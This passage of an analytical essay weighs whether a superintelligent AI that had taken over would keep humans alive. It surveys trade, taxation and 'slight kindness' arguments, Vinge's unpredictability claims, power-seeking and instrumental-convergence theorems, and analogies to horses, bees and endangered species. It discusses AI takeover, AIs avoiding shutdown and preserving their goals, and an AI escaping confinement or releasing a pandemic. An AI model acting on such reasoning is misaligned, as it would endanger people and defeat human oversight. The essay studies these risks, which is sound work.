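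But the least demanding way to satisfy a weak preference might not be good for people. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take the most resources, followed by keeping people's bodies alive, perhaps in a shelter while the oceans boil, and then by keeping only digital copies. An AI willing to give up a hundred-billionth of its resources might choose the copies, which would be conversion for anyone who had not agreed to it.

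### Whether trade could support the human race

If an AI didn't care about people, perhaps they could sell it something. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 out of Arnault by selling him a biscuit. That would work only if Arnault wanted the biscuit, valued it at more than $77, and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere.

Optimists reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours for each of these batches. If each country makes everything for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50.

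Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs. They swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and each has what it wanted. Freedonia has worked 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Trade has saved Freedonia, the more productive country, one hour and Sylvania five.

The example assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. But its people need land to live on. Suppose Freedonia could save three hours of work by farming that land. Trading with the Sylvanians saves only one hour, so Freedonia would be two hours better off if it drove them out or killed them. If farming the land saved only half an hour, Freedonia would do better to trade. Comparative advantage guarantees that trading beats ignoring each other, but as a commenter in the forum discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, one side might do even better by killing the other and taking its goods.

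People could also starve in an economy where nobody stole anything. Suppose a machine can do a person's daily work on $1 of electricity, while the person needs $10 of food. If machines are plentiful, employers will pay a human about $1 for that work. Anyone who wants a job can have one, but the wage won't cover food. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) puts the chance of wages falling that low at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He expects rapid innovation to hold wages up at first, perhaps for many years. In the long run, though, he expects innovation to slow, machines to compete with farms for land and energy, and wages to fall to about the cost of running a machine. He notes that people might still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. Under a hostile AI, that would require the AI to respect their claims.

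The case for trade is stronger in the short run. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* points out that ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning, if people could tell the ants what to do. AIs and humans can already talk to each other, so a vast difference in power would not immediately make humans useless. Soares expects trade to end once the AI can rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner. People keep cows partly because they cannot yet build anything better out of the same material, and they kept far fewer horses once they had cars.

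### Whether a patient AI would tax people

The economist Henry Thompson (2025) makes a more careful case for coexistence in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Thompson imagines an AI that cares nothing for humans, that nobody can punish or escape, and that wants zinc for its paperclips. It could take all of humans' zinc, but they would then see little point in mining more. Thompson compares the AI to a dictator who plans to stay in power and therefore taxes his subjects without ruining them.

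Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, *s* what it can take in each later year from people who have stopped trying, and *T* what it can collect every year as tax. Let δ be how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. It should tax people if

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the right-hand side is 60/90. So the AI taxes people if it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be much more patient than that.

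His model leaves out the option of replacing the humans. A more patient AI has less reason to rob people, but a very patient one is also the most willing to invest in getting rid of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI could kill everyone, spend five years building robots on their land while producing nothing, and then get 60 units a year for ever. An AI that valued each year half as much as the one before would rob people at once. At 80%, it would tax them, and at 95%, it would replace them.

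Thompson anticipates this objection and answers that an AI would leave zinc mining to humans because it would have better things to do, such as designing machines for interstellar travel. This argument again relies on comparative advantage, and it fails if a simple robot can mine zinc using fewer resources than a miner needs to live. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and might harm them only by accident, and suggests that people could bribe it to be careful, but it is hard to see what they would offer. His proposal that people refuse to produce more than they need until the AI pays in advance has the same problem.

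AIs' dependence on people might protect people more if people chose which AIs survived. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), evolution could favour AIs that benefit humans if AIs sometimes break down and people tend to restore the ones that treated them well. But this advantage disappears as AIs learn to restore themselves, or become so numerous that people can help only a few. An AI population that no longer needs people can keep growing while the human population declines.

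### Whether an AI would care a little

In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another 2023 post by Soares, Christiano argues from humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. Humans care slightly about weaker creatures, including ones that can do nothing for them in return. This concern is far too weak to close slaughterhouses, but it is well above a trillionth. He sees no good reason to be confident that AIs would have no such concern.

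His case relies on preferences being messy. A mind with one neat goal either cares about humans or doesn't. A mind with thousands of loosely connected preferences has many chances to include some concern for the civilisation that made it, especially if it learned by imitating people and people rewarded it for seeming kind. Very small amounts of kindness also use so few resources that neither evolution nor training would select strongly against them.

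Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a series of accidents. People needed to trade favours, used empathy to predict one another, and lived in small groups where most of their neighbours were allies. Their religions also happened to encourage kindness. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from this list of about ten items. If many different things can each make a mind somewhat kinder, other minds will probably have some of them, or others that nobody has listed.

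He takes one objection more seriously. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very intelligent, and had little time to adjust them afterwards. Developers keep training an AI as it grows more capable, so training might remove any kindness that got in the way. Christiano replies that this would happen only if kindness lowered the AI's scores. Kindness might lower them if companies trained AIs for long enough on tasks that reward ruthlessness.

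Yudkowsky agrees that very slight concern would be enough to save people, but denies that it would be easier to produce than full concern. In a 2023 interview, published as *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he said that programmers would have to write all of Windows 11 even to make a computer that runs it only a tiny fraction of the time. Similarly, an AI that cares about people by one part in a billion would still need the right idea of what caring about them means.

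This is a strong point against anyone who plans to build in a little kindness as an easy alternative to solving the whole problem. It is weaker against Christiano, who thinks an AI might pick up some kindness without anybody planning it. Systems trained on human writing do pick up many human habits that nobody specified, whereas no computer acquires an operating system by accident. The comparison is fair only if incomplete caring would be as useless as an incomplete copy of Windows.

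### What an AI might preserve instead

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's concern for humans would be useless, or worse, if the AI had only some of humanity's values. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, they write that an AI with all of humanity's values might give people a small, pleasant corner of the universe, even if it gave those values little weight. An AI with only some of them might instead keep something that people would not recognise as a good life, or as human.

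They suppose for the sake of argument that an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which far outnumber humans. Or it might decide that bodies take up too much matter and move everyone into a simulation, where the first person to master the controls would become dictator for ever.

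They also doubt that any such preference would stay separate from the AI's other preferences. A person who wants to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change a few things about them. Soares told Christiano that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about "something kinda like humans", but he does not count an improved imitation as survival.

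Christiano thinks this is too pessimistic about what it means to care for someone. In the exchange under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he says that ordinary people trying to help some creatures would try something else if they found that the creatures hated the help. They would not need a perfect theory of what the creatures wanted in order to avoid murdering them. Another reader adds that anyone worried about getting it wrong could leave the creatures alone.

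Much depends on whether the AI cares about the people who already exist or about humanity as something it would like the world to contain. One reader said that he loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not mind a future without any. An AI that felt the same about humans might treat them gently and then let them die out. Someone in the discussion of Soares's earlier post instead imagined an AI that would never have created humans but respected the boundaries of any being that already existed. It would leave people alone for the same reason it would leave intelligent octopuses alone. Such respect would protect people much better than affection for humanity in general.

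An AI's concern for humans could be enough to save them and still be very limited. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses for its own purposes, but only 10 for each star it gives to humans. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, so it would give up the Solar System to avoid that, but it would never give humans a second star.

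An AI might also acquire unpleasant human preferences. Another reader asked Christiano why an AI that can pick up a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also pick up a trillionth part of enjoying power over others or watching enemies suffer. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflicted with what they wanted. He disputed only the claim that it would have no preference about them and would kill them for a trivial gain.

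During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep existing humans but warp them in some direction it preferred. On this view, humans are less likely to go extinct and more likely to be altered. Christiano is more convincing on whether an AI would have any concern for humans, since neither Soares nor Yudkowsky explains how anyone could be so sure that it would have none. But he gives much less support for the idea that the AI would leave people as they are.

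### When slight concern would not be enough

An AI that cared about people in the right way might still kill them if sparing them meant giving up more than the usual estimates suggest. The figure of a billionth assumes that the AI is patient. If it valued each year 1% less than the one before, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08% of everything it hoped for, more than 800,000 times the usual figure. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less dangerous, because it would have less to gain from a takeover whose benefits were years away and more reason to accept a deal that people offered now. Some researchers want to train AIs to care only about the short term so that they won't seek power. Thompson warns that such an AI, if it became powerful anyway, would have less reason to hold back from taking everything.

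Competition between AIs could have the same effect as impatience. If two AIs have equal amounts of industry that doubles every month, and one stops for a month to protect the Earth, its share of the total falls from a half to a third. They would lose almost nothing if both stopped, but stopping alone would put either one too far behind. They might agree to slow down together if each could check that the other was doing so. But as a commenter on Soares's post pointed out, several AIs that are good at making agreements might also divide everything among themselves and leave humans out.

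Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover, because an AI fighting an equal may need to seize whatever it can as fast as possible. In such a conflict, even an AI that cared about people might kill them. Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources and expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, that AI would lose almost nothing by sparing people, and their survival would depend mainly on whether it cared about them.

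People could also die during the takeover. A weak AI might release a pandemic to stop humans from resisting, or carry out a threat to make them back down. Sparing everyone at that stage could noticeably reduce its chance of winning, and Greenblatt thinks very slight concern would do little to restrain it. Only an AI that ranked human lives among its main priorities would accept a much greater risk of defeat. Offers from aliens or simulators might come too late if the AI did not consider them until after the fighting.

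The last danger is that the AI would never get round to sparing humans. People and organisations seldom act on their smallest priorities, even easy ones, because each takes some attention. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would want to keep humans alive, know that it wanted to, and still do nothing. An AI managing a solar system's industry could presumably assign a copy of itself to the job, though it would have to do so before the oceans boiled.

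## Whether humans can predict the decisions of a smarter agent

Vernor Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him in a letter that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. Vinge came to think that no author can write a character much smarter than the author, because the author has to think of everything the character thinks of.

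In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to work out where technology was heading had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could not predict what the greater-than-human minds beyond it would do.

Writers can portray characters smarter than themselves by spending a month on a deduction that the detective makes in a second, or by simply stating that the hero outwitted everybody. Vinge's essay does the second. He argued that nobody could keep a superhuman AI confined, because an AI that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free, but he didn't say what the advice would be. He also named human extinction as one possible result. So even Vinge could say much more about the outcomes than about the steps leading to them.

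### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction, mentioned earlier, turns Vinge's difficulty into three steps:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So that person would be as smart as the superintelligence, which its definition rules out.

The proof works only if line 1 means predicting all the decisions. Someone who could predict only a few of them would not be as smart as the superintelligence, so there would be no contradiction. Suppose a superintelligence makes a million decisions, and humans correctly predict all but one, which is about the shape of a bolt. Yampolskiy's conclusion would be true, but humans would still know what was going to happen to them.

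Yampolskiy denies only that anyone can predict a smarter agent's specific actions "precisely and consistently". In a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) concede that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. They add that the proof does not rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and they ask how much predictability would be sufficient.

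For a single decision, the step from line 2 to line 3 also fails. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will capture an undefended queen without being a grandmaster. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in a reference work on AI safety, argues that anyone who always knew the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well as it did. But a reader of the entry points out that a person could, in principle, work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get every move right. That would take an absurdly long time, although running a second copy of the program would not. Either way, the person would know Deep Blue's next move without having become any better at chess.

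The entry also restricts the principle to activities too complicated to play perfectly. A superintelligence could do no better at noughts and crosses than a careful child, who could correctly predict a draw.

None of this shows that people *can* predict whether an AI would keep humans. A question with only two possible answers may still depend on reasoning that nobody can follow. A chess game has only three possible results, but a beginner looking at a complicated position often can't tell which is coming. The proof leaves the question open, and so does the comparison with a family dog that Walsh mentions in his CNA commentary. A dog cannot imagine thermonuclear war, but it can predict its dinner because it has years of experience with its owner. Humans have no such experience with a superintelligence, and even the dog's predictions fail when its owner takes it to the vet.

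### Why a chess engine's victory is easier to predict than its moves

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win. According to Arbital, the stronger people believe a chess program to be, the surer they are that it will win and the less sure they are of its next move, a combination known as Vingean uncertainty.

Uncertainty about a smarter agent's choices differs from uncertainty about random events. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator with no idea which it will choose gives each a probability of 5%. The spectator would give the same probabilities for a player who chose moves by rolling a 20-sided die, but should expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. A strange move by the random player is probably a blunder, whereas a strange move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage that the spectator missed.

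The spectator can expect a win only because they know what Deep Blue is trying to do. In one variant of chess, the winner is the first player to lose all their pieces. A spectator who didn't know which of the two games a machine was playing couldn't predict whether it would try to keep its pieces or lose them, even if they knew how strong it was.

The same is true of humanity's fate. Let *g* be the probability that an AI's goals favour keeping humans, and *q* the probability that the AI gets what it wants. Suppose, to keep things simple, that its goals favour either keeping humans or removing them, and that the opposite happens if it fails. Then

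P(humans survive) = *gq* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *q*)

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the AI wants humans to survive (*g*) and a 60% chance that it achieves what it wants (*q*). Humans then have a 54% chance of survival. If the AI becomes so capable that *q* is 99%, their chance rises to about 70%, almost the same as *g*. Greater intelligence removes almost all the uncertainty about whether the AI will succeed, so the main remaining uncertainty about humanity's fate is what goals a superintelligence would have.

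Bostrom made a hopeful version of this point in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes. He argued that people should be able to influence the first superintelligence's values because they will build it. To predict the distant future, they might only have to work out what its makers will value. There may be fairly few plausible answers, and for each one the world would gradually fill with whatever the makers valued. This forecast assumes that developers can give an AI the values they intend. If they can't, the list of plausible values becomes much longer.

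Mathematical results on undecidability limit what developers can learn about an AI's goals by analysing its program. According to Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no general method can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in a particular way, such as producing a certain output. Brcic and Yampolskiy infer that no method can always recognise a harmful program before it acts, or verify the behaviour of every intelligent agent. They conclude that such results rule out guarantees of 100%. But the theorem only rules out methods that work for all programs, so somebody might still prove that one particular program is harmless, or become 99% confident of it by testing. The theorem also applies however intelligent a program is, so it gives no reason to think that an AI becomes less predictable as it becomes more intelligent.

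### Whether unknown goals lead to predictable behaviour

Knowing an AI's goal may not be enough to predict whether it would keep humans around. A spectator who is sure that Deep Blue will win a chess game cannot tell whether a particular pawn will still be on the board at the end, because the pawn matters only as a means to victory. Humans would be in the pawn's position under an indifferent AI, so forecasting what would happen to them would require predicting something about the means the AI would use.

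Although Yampolskiy published a proof that superintelligence is unpredictable, he believes humans can make at least one prediction about every superintelligence. He writes that final goals can be completely arbitrary but that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. Omohundro and Bostrom had defended this idea informally, and others have since tried to find out how much of it they can prove.

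#### Shuffled rewards

The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They model an agent in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent moves from state to state and gets a reward that depends on where it is. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much it values later rewards. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent behaves optimally, meaning it always collects as much reward as possible.

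In their main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. In the right-hand room, it can settle for good in either of two states. In the left-hand room, it can settle in only one, though it can keep stepping into another and back. Turner and colleagues define the agent's power in a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

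V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have been given, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state where the agent can settle in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two random numbers. The corresponding state on the left has a power of about 0.58 for a very patient agent.

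Turner and colleagues then prove that, in worlds with the right symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open. "Most" here means that if you shuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the choice with more options as will favour the choice with fewer.

Suppose a patient agent can settle in any of 1,000 states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward. If the rewards are shuffled among the states, shutdown gets the highest one in only 1 of every 1,000 arrangements. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive lets the player reach thousands of other states. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring system.

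Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense, and they say nobody yet has a formal understanding of when, or whether, power-seeking takes power away from others. Their theorems therefore support a prediction about shutdown, at least for ideal agents in small artificial worlds, but not one about human survival.

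Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts even the prediction about shutdown. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with a huge network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters can move around freely but never leave, and it does only harmless things there, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, which would give developers an easy way to make a dangerous AI harmless. If a clever agent would instead ignore the number of states in Dreamland because they are all much the same, then it also shouldn't matter that shutdown is only one state.

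This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, but it does not show that an AI would let people switch it off. A paperclip maximizer would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland because it could make no paperclips in either. Its behaviour is predictable because its goal concerns the outside world, and the number of states matters little.

Thorstad also argues that shuffling an agent's values provides little evidence about which values it is likely to have. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could have the reverse preference, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. The argument is convincing for Thorstad, whose upbringing gave him a conscience, but its strength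 for an AI depends on how reliably training does the same. Even if training were unreliable, nobody has shown that it would make every shuffle equally likely.

Thorstad's broadest complaint is that people who worry about power-seeking treat several separate claims as one. An AI might not pursue power even if power would be useful to it, and it might pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI would lack such scruples or override them. The theorems cannot show this, because they describe what most possible rewards favour, not what any real system cares about.

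#### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires would be a random sample of all possible desires, and asks what people could then predict. He represents the AI's desires by giving a number to every way the world might turn out. The AI chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely the act makes each outcome. Gallow's sampling is neutral in three respects:

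- Nobody expects the AI to like one outcome more than another.
- It is as likely to like an outcome by a given amount more than average as by the same amount less.
- Knowing how much it likes some outcomes reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

Given any two acts, an AI with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one. If its only options were to kill humans or leave them alone, it would have a 50% chance of doing either.

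With three or more options, the AI has a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result may be extremely attractive or extremely unattractive. An act that could lead to many different results is more likely to be close to average, because the good and bad possibilities partly cancel out. So the best act on the list is more likely to be one with a predictable result, and so is the worst. If the AI's liking for each outcome follows the same bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

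√(*p*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *p*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + ...)

where each *p* is the probability of one outcome. This comes to 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two results, and 0.1 for an even chance of a hundred. The effect on behaviour can be small. In an illustration with three acts, Gallow gives them probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that, out of *n* options, the AI has at least a 1 in 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance of choosing any particular one. With three options this is 25%, whichever option someone is worried about.

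Gallow finds two more biases in decisions that have several stages. One is a tendency to make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, and the AI can either take today's prize and end the game or wait and choose one of the other nine tomorrow. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the AI has a nine in ten chance of waiting.

The AI also tends to preserve its own desires. In Gallow's example, an AI that will later choose between *a* and *b* can first change its desires so that it is sure to choose *a*. If it keeps them, it will get whichever option it now prefers. Even if it also has random feelings about having its desires changed, it will keep them about two times in three, because the higher of two random numbers usually beats a third. Preserving desires is one of the means on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing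 Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow considers whether each bias makes human extinction more likely, and thinks it far from clear that any of them does. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to kill them would depend on how they responded, so the attempt might leave a great deal to chance. Humans might reduce an AI's future choices by threatening it, or increase them by giving it more situations to deal with. They might try to change its desires or help to satisfy them.

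He also shows that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. Suppose the AI can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. An AI with random desires will probably play, since this could lead to many more choices.

Even if a superintelligent AI is biased towards killing people, it might not be likely to do so. Gallow points out that someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

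The weakest part of Gallow's model is the assumption that liking one outcome reveals nothing about liking others. An AI that likes a world with a billion paperclips will almost certainly like one with a billion and one. Real goals have patterns like this, and these patterns make steel and electricity useful for so many purposes. If an AI's preferences were as disconnected as he assumes, it would be surprising if resources helped with most of them. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft of the article, he tells a reader that his method is the most natural way he could find to spread probability over possible desires, and asks anyone who objects to propose a better one. The challenge is fair, and until somebody meets it, his results show how little follows from complete ignorance of an AI's goals. They show much less about AIs whose goals come from training.

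#### The range of things an agent could bring about

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the idea of convergence than Gallow does. He models an agent moving through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. He measures the agent's power by the range of "lotteries" it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. For example, an agent that can only toss a coin between two outcomes has one lottery, and it would have more if it could also choose either outcome directly.

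Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its goals are random. By this he means that people have no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another, that they can rule out no set of preferences in advance, and that it is not indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that its preferences are unconnected. He then compares two positions, A and B, using four definitions of "more power":

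| Position A gives more power than B because | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery that B offers, and others | It is more likely to choose A than B |
| It extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | It almost certainly chooses A |
| It offers a copy of B's lotteries with the outcomes swapped around, and others | It is at least as likely to choose A as B |
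| It extends such a copy in every direction | It is more likely to choose A than B |

The definition in the top row covers survival reasonably well. A destroyed agent can't act, so it has only one lottery available. An agent that survives can usually still get that lottery by doing nothing, and it has others too. The same reasoning applies to free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney also shows that an agent may give something up or take some risk to get more power.

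But many positions can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of one third. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others with a probability of one sixth. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster should choose the first position, where it is certain to avoid it, because in the second it would have a one in six chance of suffering it. An agent that only wants one particular outcome should choose the second position, which raises its chance of success from a third to a half.

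The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility could do no better than this, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Such an agent will usually want the power unless it would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it or can expect to do very well without it. Tarsney thinks that convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AIs will do in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much power.

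Tarsney's result is therefore most informative about the kind of AI that people worry about most. It supports the prediction that an AI with random goals would probably seek nearly absolute power if it had a good chance of getting it. That doesn't settle whether humans would survive. Tarsney leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are so polite that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody has lost any. He expects one agent's gain in power to be at least partly another's loss when agents want different things and won't give way. That probably describes humans and an AI with random goals, so it would be reasonable to fear disempowerment.

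An AI with absolute power could kill everyone or keep everyone alive, depending on which outcome it preferred. Tarsney's assumptions make every outcome equally likely to be the AI's favourite, but they don't determine what share of the outcomes contain humans. If the only outcomes are "humans live" and "humans die", the share is half. If each outcome is a different arrangement of all the atoms in the Solar System, hardly any contain humans. The model provides no basis for choosing between these descriptions, so it doesn't give a definite probability of survival.

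Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AIs would have random goals. He says their goals might predictably turn out to be harmless or even benevolent. But he shows that if they don't, and the AI has a real chance of taking over, people should not rely on it to pass up the chance.

### What "good reasons" would predict

People who say that a superintelligence would act only on good reasons are themselves predicting the decisions of a smarter agent. They can do this only if some things about such an agent are predictable, and some are. But their prediction doesn't tell us what the agent will try to achieve. Deep Blue will almost certainly have good reasons for its moves, for example, but that would be equally true if it were trying to lose.

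Given its goal, a paperclip maximizer would have good reasons to kill everyone. Someone who knew only that an AI reasoned well could not tell what its reasons would be.

The limits of prediction are a bigger problem for another premise of the argument for safety, that there is no well-grounded reason to destroy or convert humanity. This premise covers every possible reason, including those that only a superintelligence could discover. A weak chess player who sees no reason for Deep Blue to sacrifice its queen cannot safely conclude that it won't. Similarly, Kornetzke's list of alternatives to extermination shows that an AI would have other options, but not that it would find any of them better. An AI might also discover a new reason to keep humans, and people cannot tell in advance which kind of reason, if any, it would find.

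## How humans have treated animals and weaker societies

Humans gained power over less intelligent animals, and strong societies have repeatedly taken land from weaker ones. Pessimists about AI cite this history as a warning, while optimists cite it because many animals and peoples have survived.

### Horses and mules

The United States had about 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 88%. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) attributes the losses to the mechanisation of farming and transport. Farmers had nothing against their horses, but tractors worked faster, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), and a 1943 study in the South found that tractors cut the operating expenses of some tasks by up to half.

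The decline began slowly. In 1940 there was still only one tractor for every four farms, and the average farm had two work animals. The number of work animals fell by 44% between 1920 and 1940, by 46% over the next ten years, and by 57% in the eight years after that. Farmers didn't replace many of the animals that died, and they sold others for pet food. The number slaughtered for pet food equalled 6% of the decline in 1940 and 49% in 1956.

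Horse numbers have since recovered somewhat. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* puts the population at 6.65 million. Racing, competition and recreation each add around $15 billion directly to the economy, while traditional work adds $2.6 billion. The council is a lobbying organisation and benefits from high estimates, and estimates vary widely. It reported 9.2 million horses for 2003. The Department of Agriculture had counted only 3.75 million horses, ponies, donkeys and mules the year before, because it left out most animals kept away from commercial farms. But Kilby is fairly confident that numbers have risen since the 1950s.

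Mules did much worse than horses. Klinkenborg (2017), in *6 Million Mules*, puts their number at nearly 6 million in 1925 and 28,000 in 2007. Counts of mules are probably no more reliable than counts of horses, but the drop is far too large to be a counting error. Mules had been at least as useful as horses on southern farms, but few people wanted to race them or keep them for pleasure, so there was little other use for them when the tractor arrived.

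*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the remaining horses are those that stayed useful or that somebody loved. Even fewer would be left if people could buy artificial horses that were cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate. Humans would likewise survive only if a superintelligence found them useful or cared about them, and the page argues that they could not stay useful for long.

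People's affection for an animal can also fade. Figures in the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) show that registrations of new foals in the main American breeds fell by 55% between 2001 and 2022, although nobody invented a better substitute for horses in that period.

The comparison with horses has a weakness, however. Farmers controlled whether their horses bred, so horses became scarce once farmers stopped wanting them. Employers don't control whether people have children, so an AI that merely stopped needing human workers would not reduce the human population unless it also took the land, food or energy that people live on.

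### Honeybees

Growers still need honeybees because nothing else pollinates their crops as cheaply. They spent more than $400 million on pollination in 2024, according to USDA's *Pollination services valued at $400 million on 1.7 million acres*, and 81% of that was for almonds. Beekeepers have earned more from pollination than from honey since 2022. California's almond groves needed over 2 million colonies in 2024, equal to 99% of the country's colonies that January, as Choices reported in *Buzzing Toward Sustainability*. People truck hives across the United States to supply the groves.

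The alternatives to bees are expensive. *Economic Value of Apple Pollination in the European Union, 2000 to 2024* estimates the value of the bees' work in several ways. The estimate that assumes human workers would have to replace the insects is 50% higher than the one that counts the apples that depend on insects. Yet an apple grower can rent a colony for about $58 and needs only four or five per hectare, for a total of about $232 to $290.

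Bees are safe because nothing else pollinates crops as cheaply, and the value of their work alone would not protect them. Ploughing was as necessary in 1960 as in 1915, but by 1960 a farmer could do it more cheaply without a horse. If somebody sold a machine that pollinated a hectare of apples for $100, growers would have little reason to keep renting hives. Breeders have already developed almond trees that can fertilise themselves and need fewer bees.

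The market also protects only the domesticated honeybees that growers rent, and gives growers no reason to protect the many wild bee species. An AI that needed human labour might similarly look after its workers and ignore everyone else.

### Species that people saved and species they lost

People have also worked to save animals that are of no use to them. Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, estimate that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions since 1973. Only four protected species had definitely died out, although another 22 possibly had. Worldwide, extinction rates for birds and mammals would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times higher without conservation, according to an expert survey described in *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions*. According to that review, the estimate is too low because it counts only clear cases. One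 such case is the Chatham Island black robin of New Zealand, which had only five birds left in 1980.

This is good evidence that powerful creatures can care about weak ones without getting anything in return. But their concern is uneven. *Inevitable fates?* examined 141 bird and mammal species whose wild populations fell below 50 after 1950. Only 57% received any conservation attention, and only 36% received direct help such as captive breeding or the removal of predators. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* reports that of 928 changes in the official risk categories of land vertebrates between 1980 and 2008, only 68 were improvements, and conservation accounted for 64 of them.

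Rescue can also leave a species dependent on its rescuers. According to *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, a growing number of birds survive only because of continued human attention and funding. Humans who depended on an AI in this way would be alive, but they would have no security if its priorities changed.

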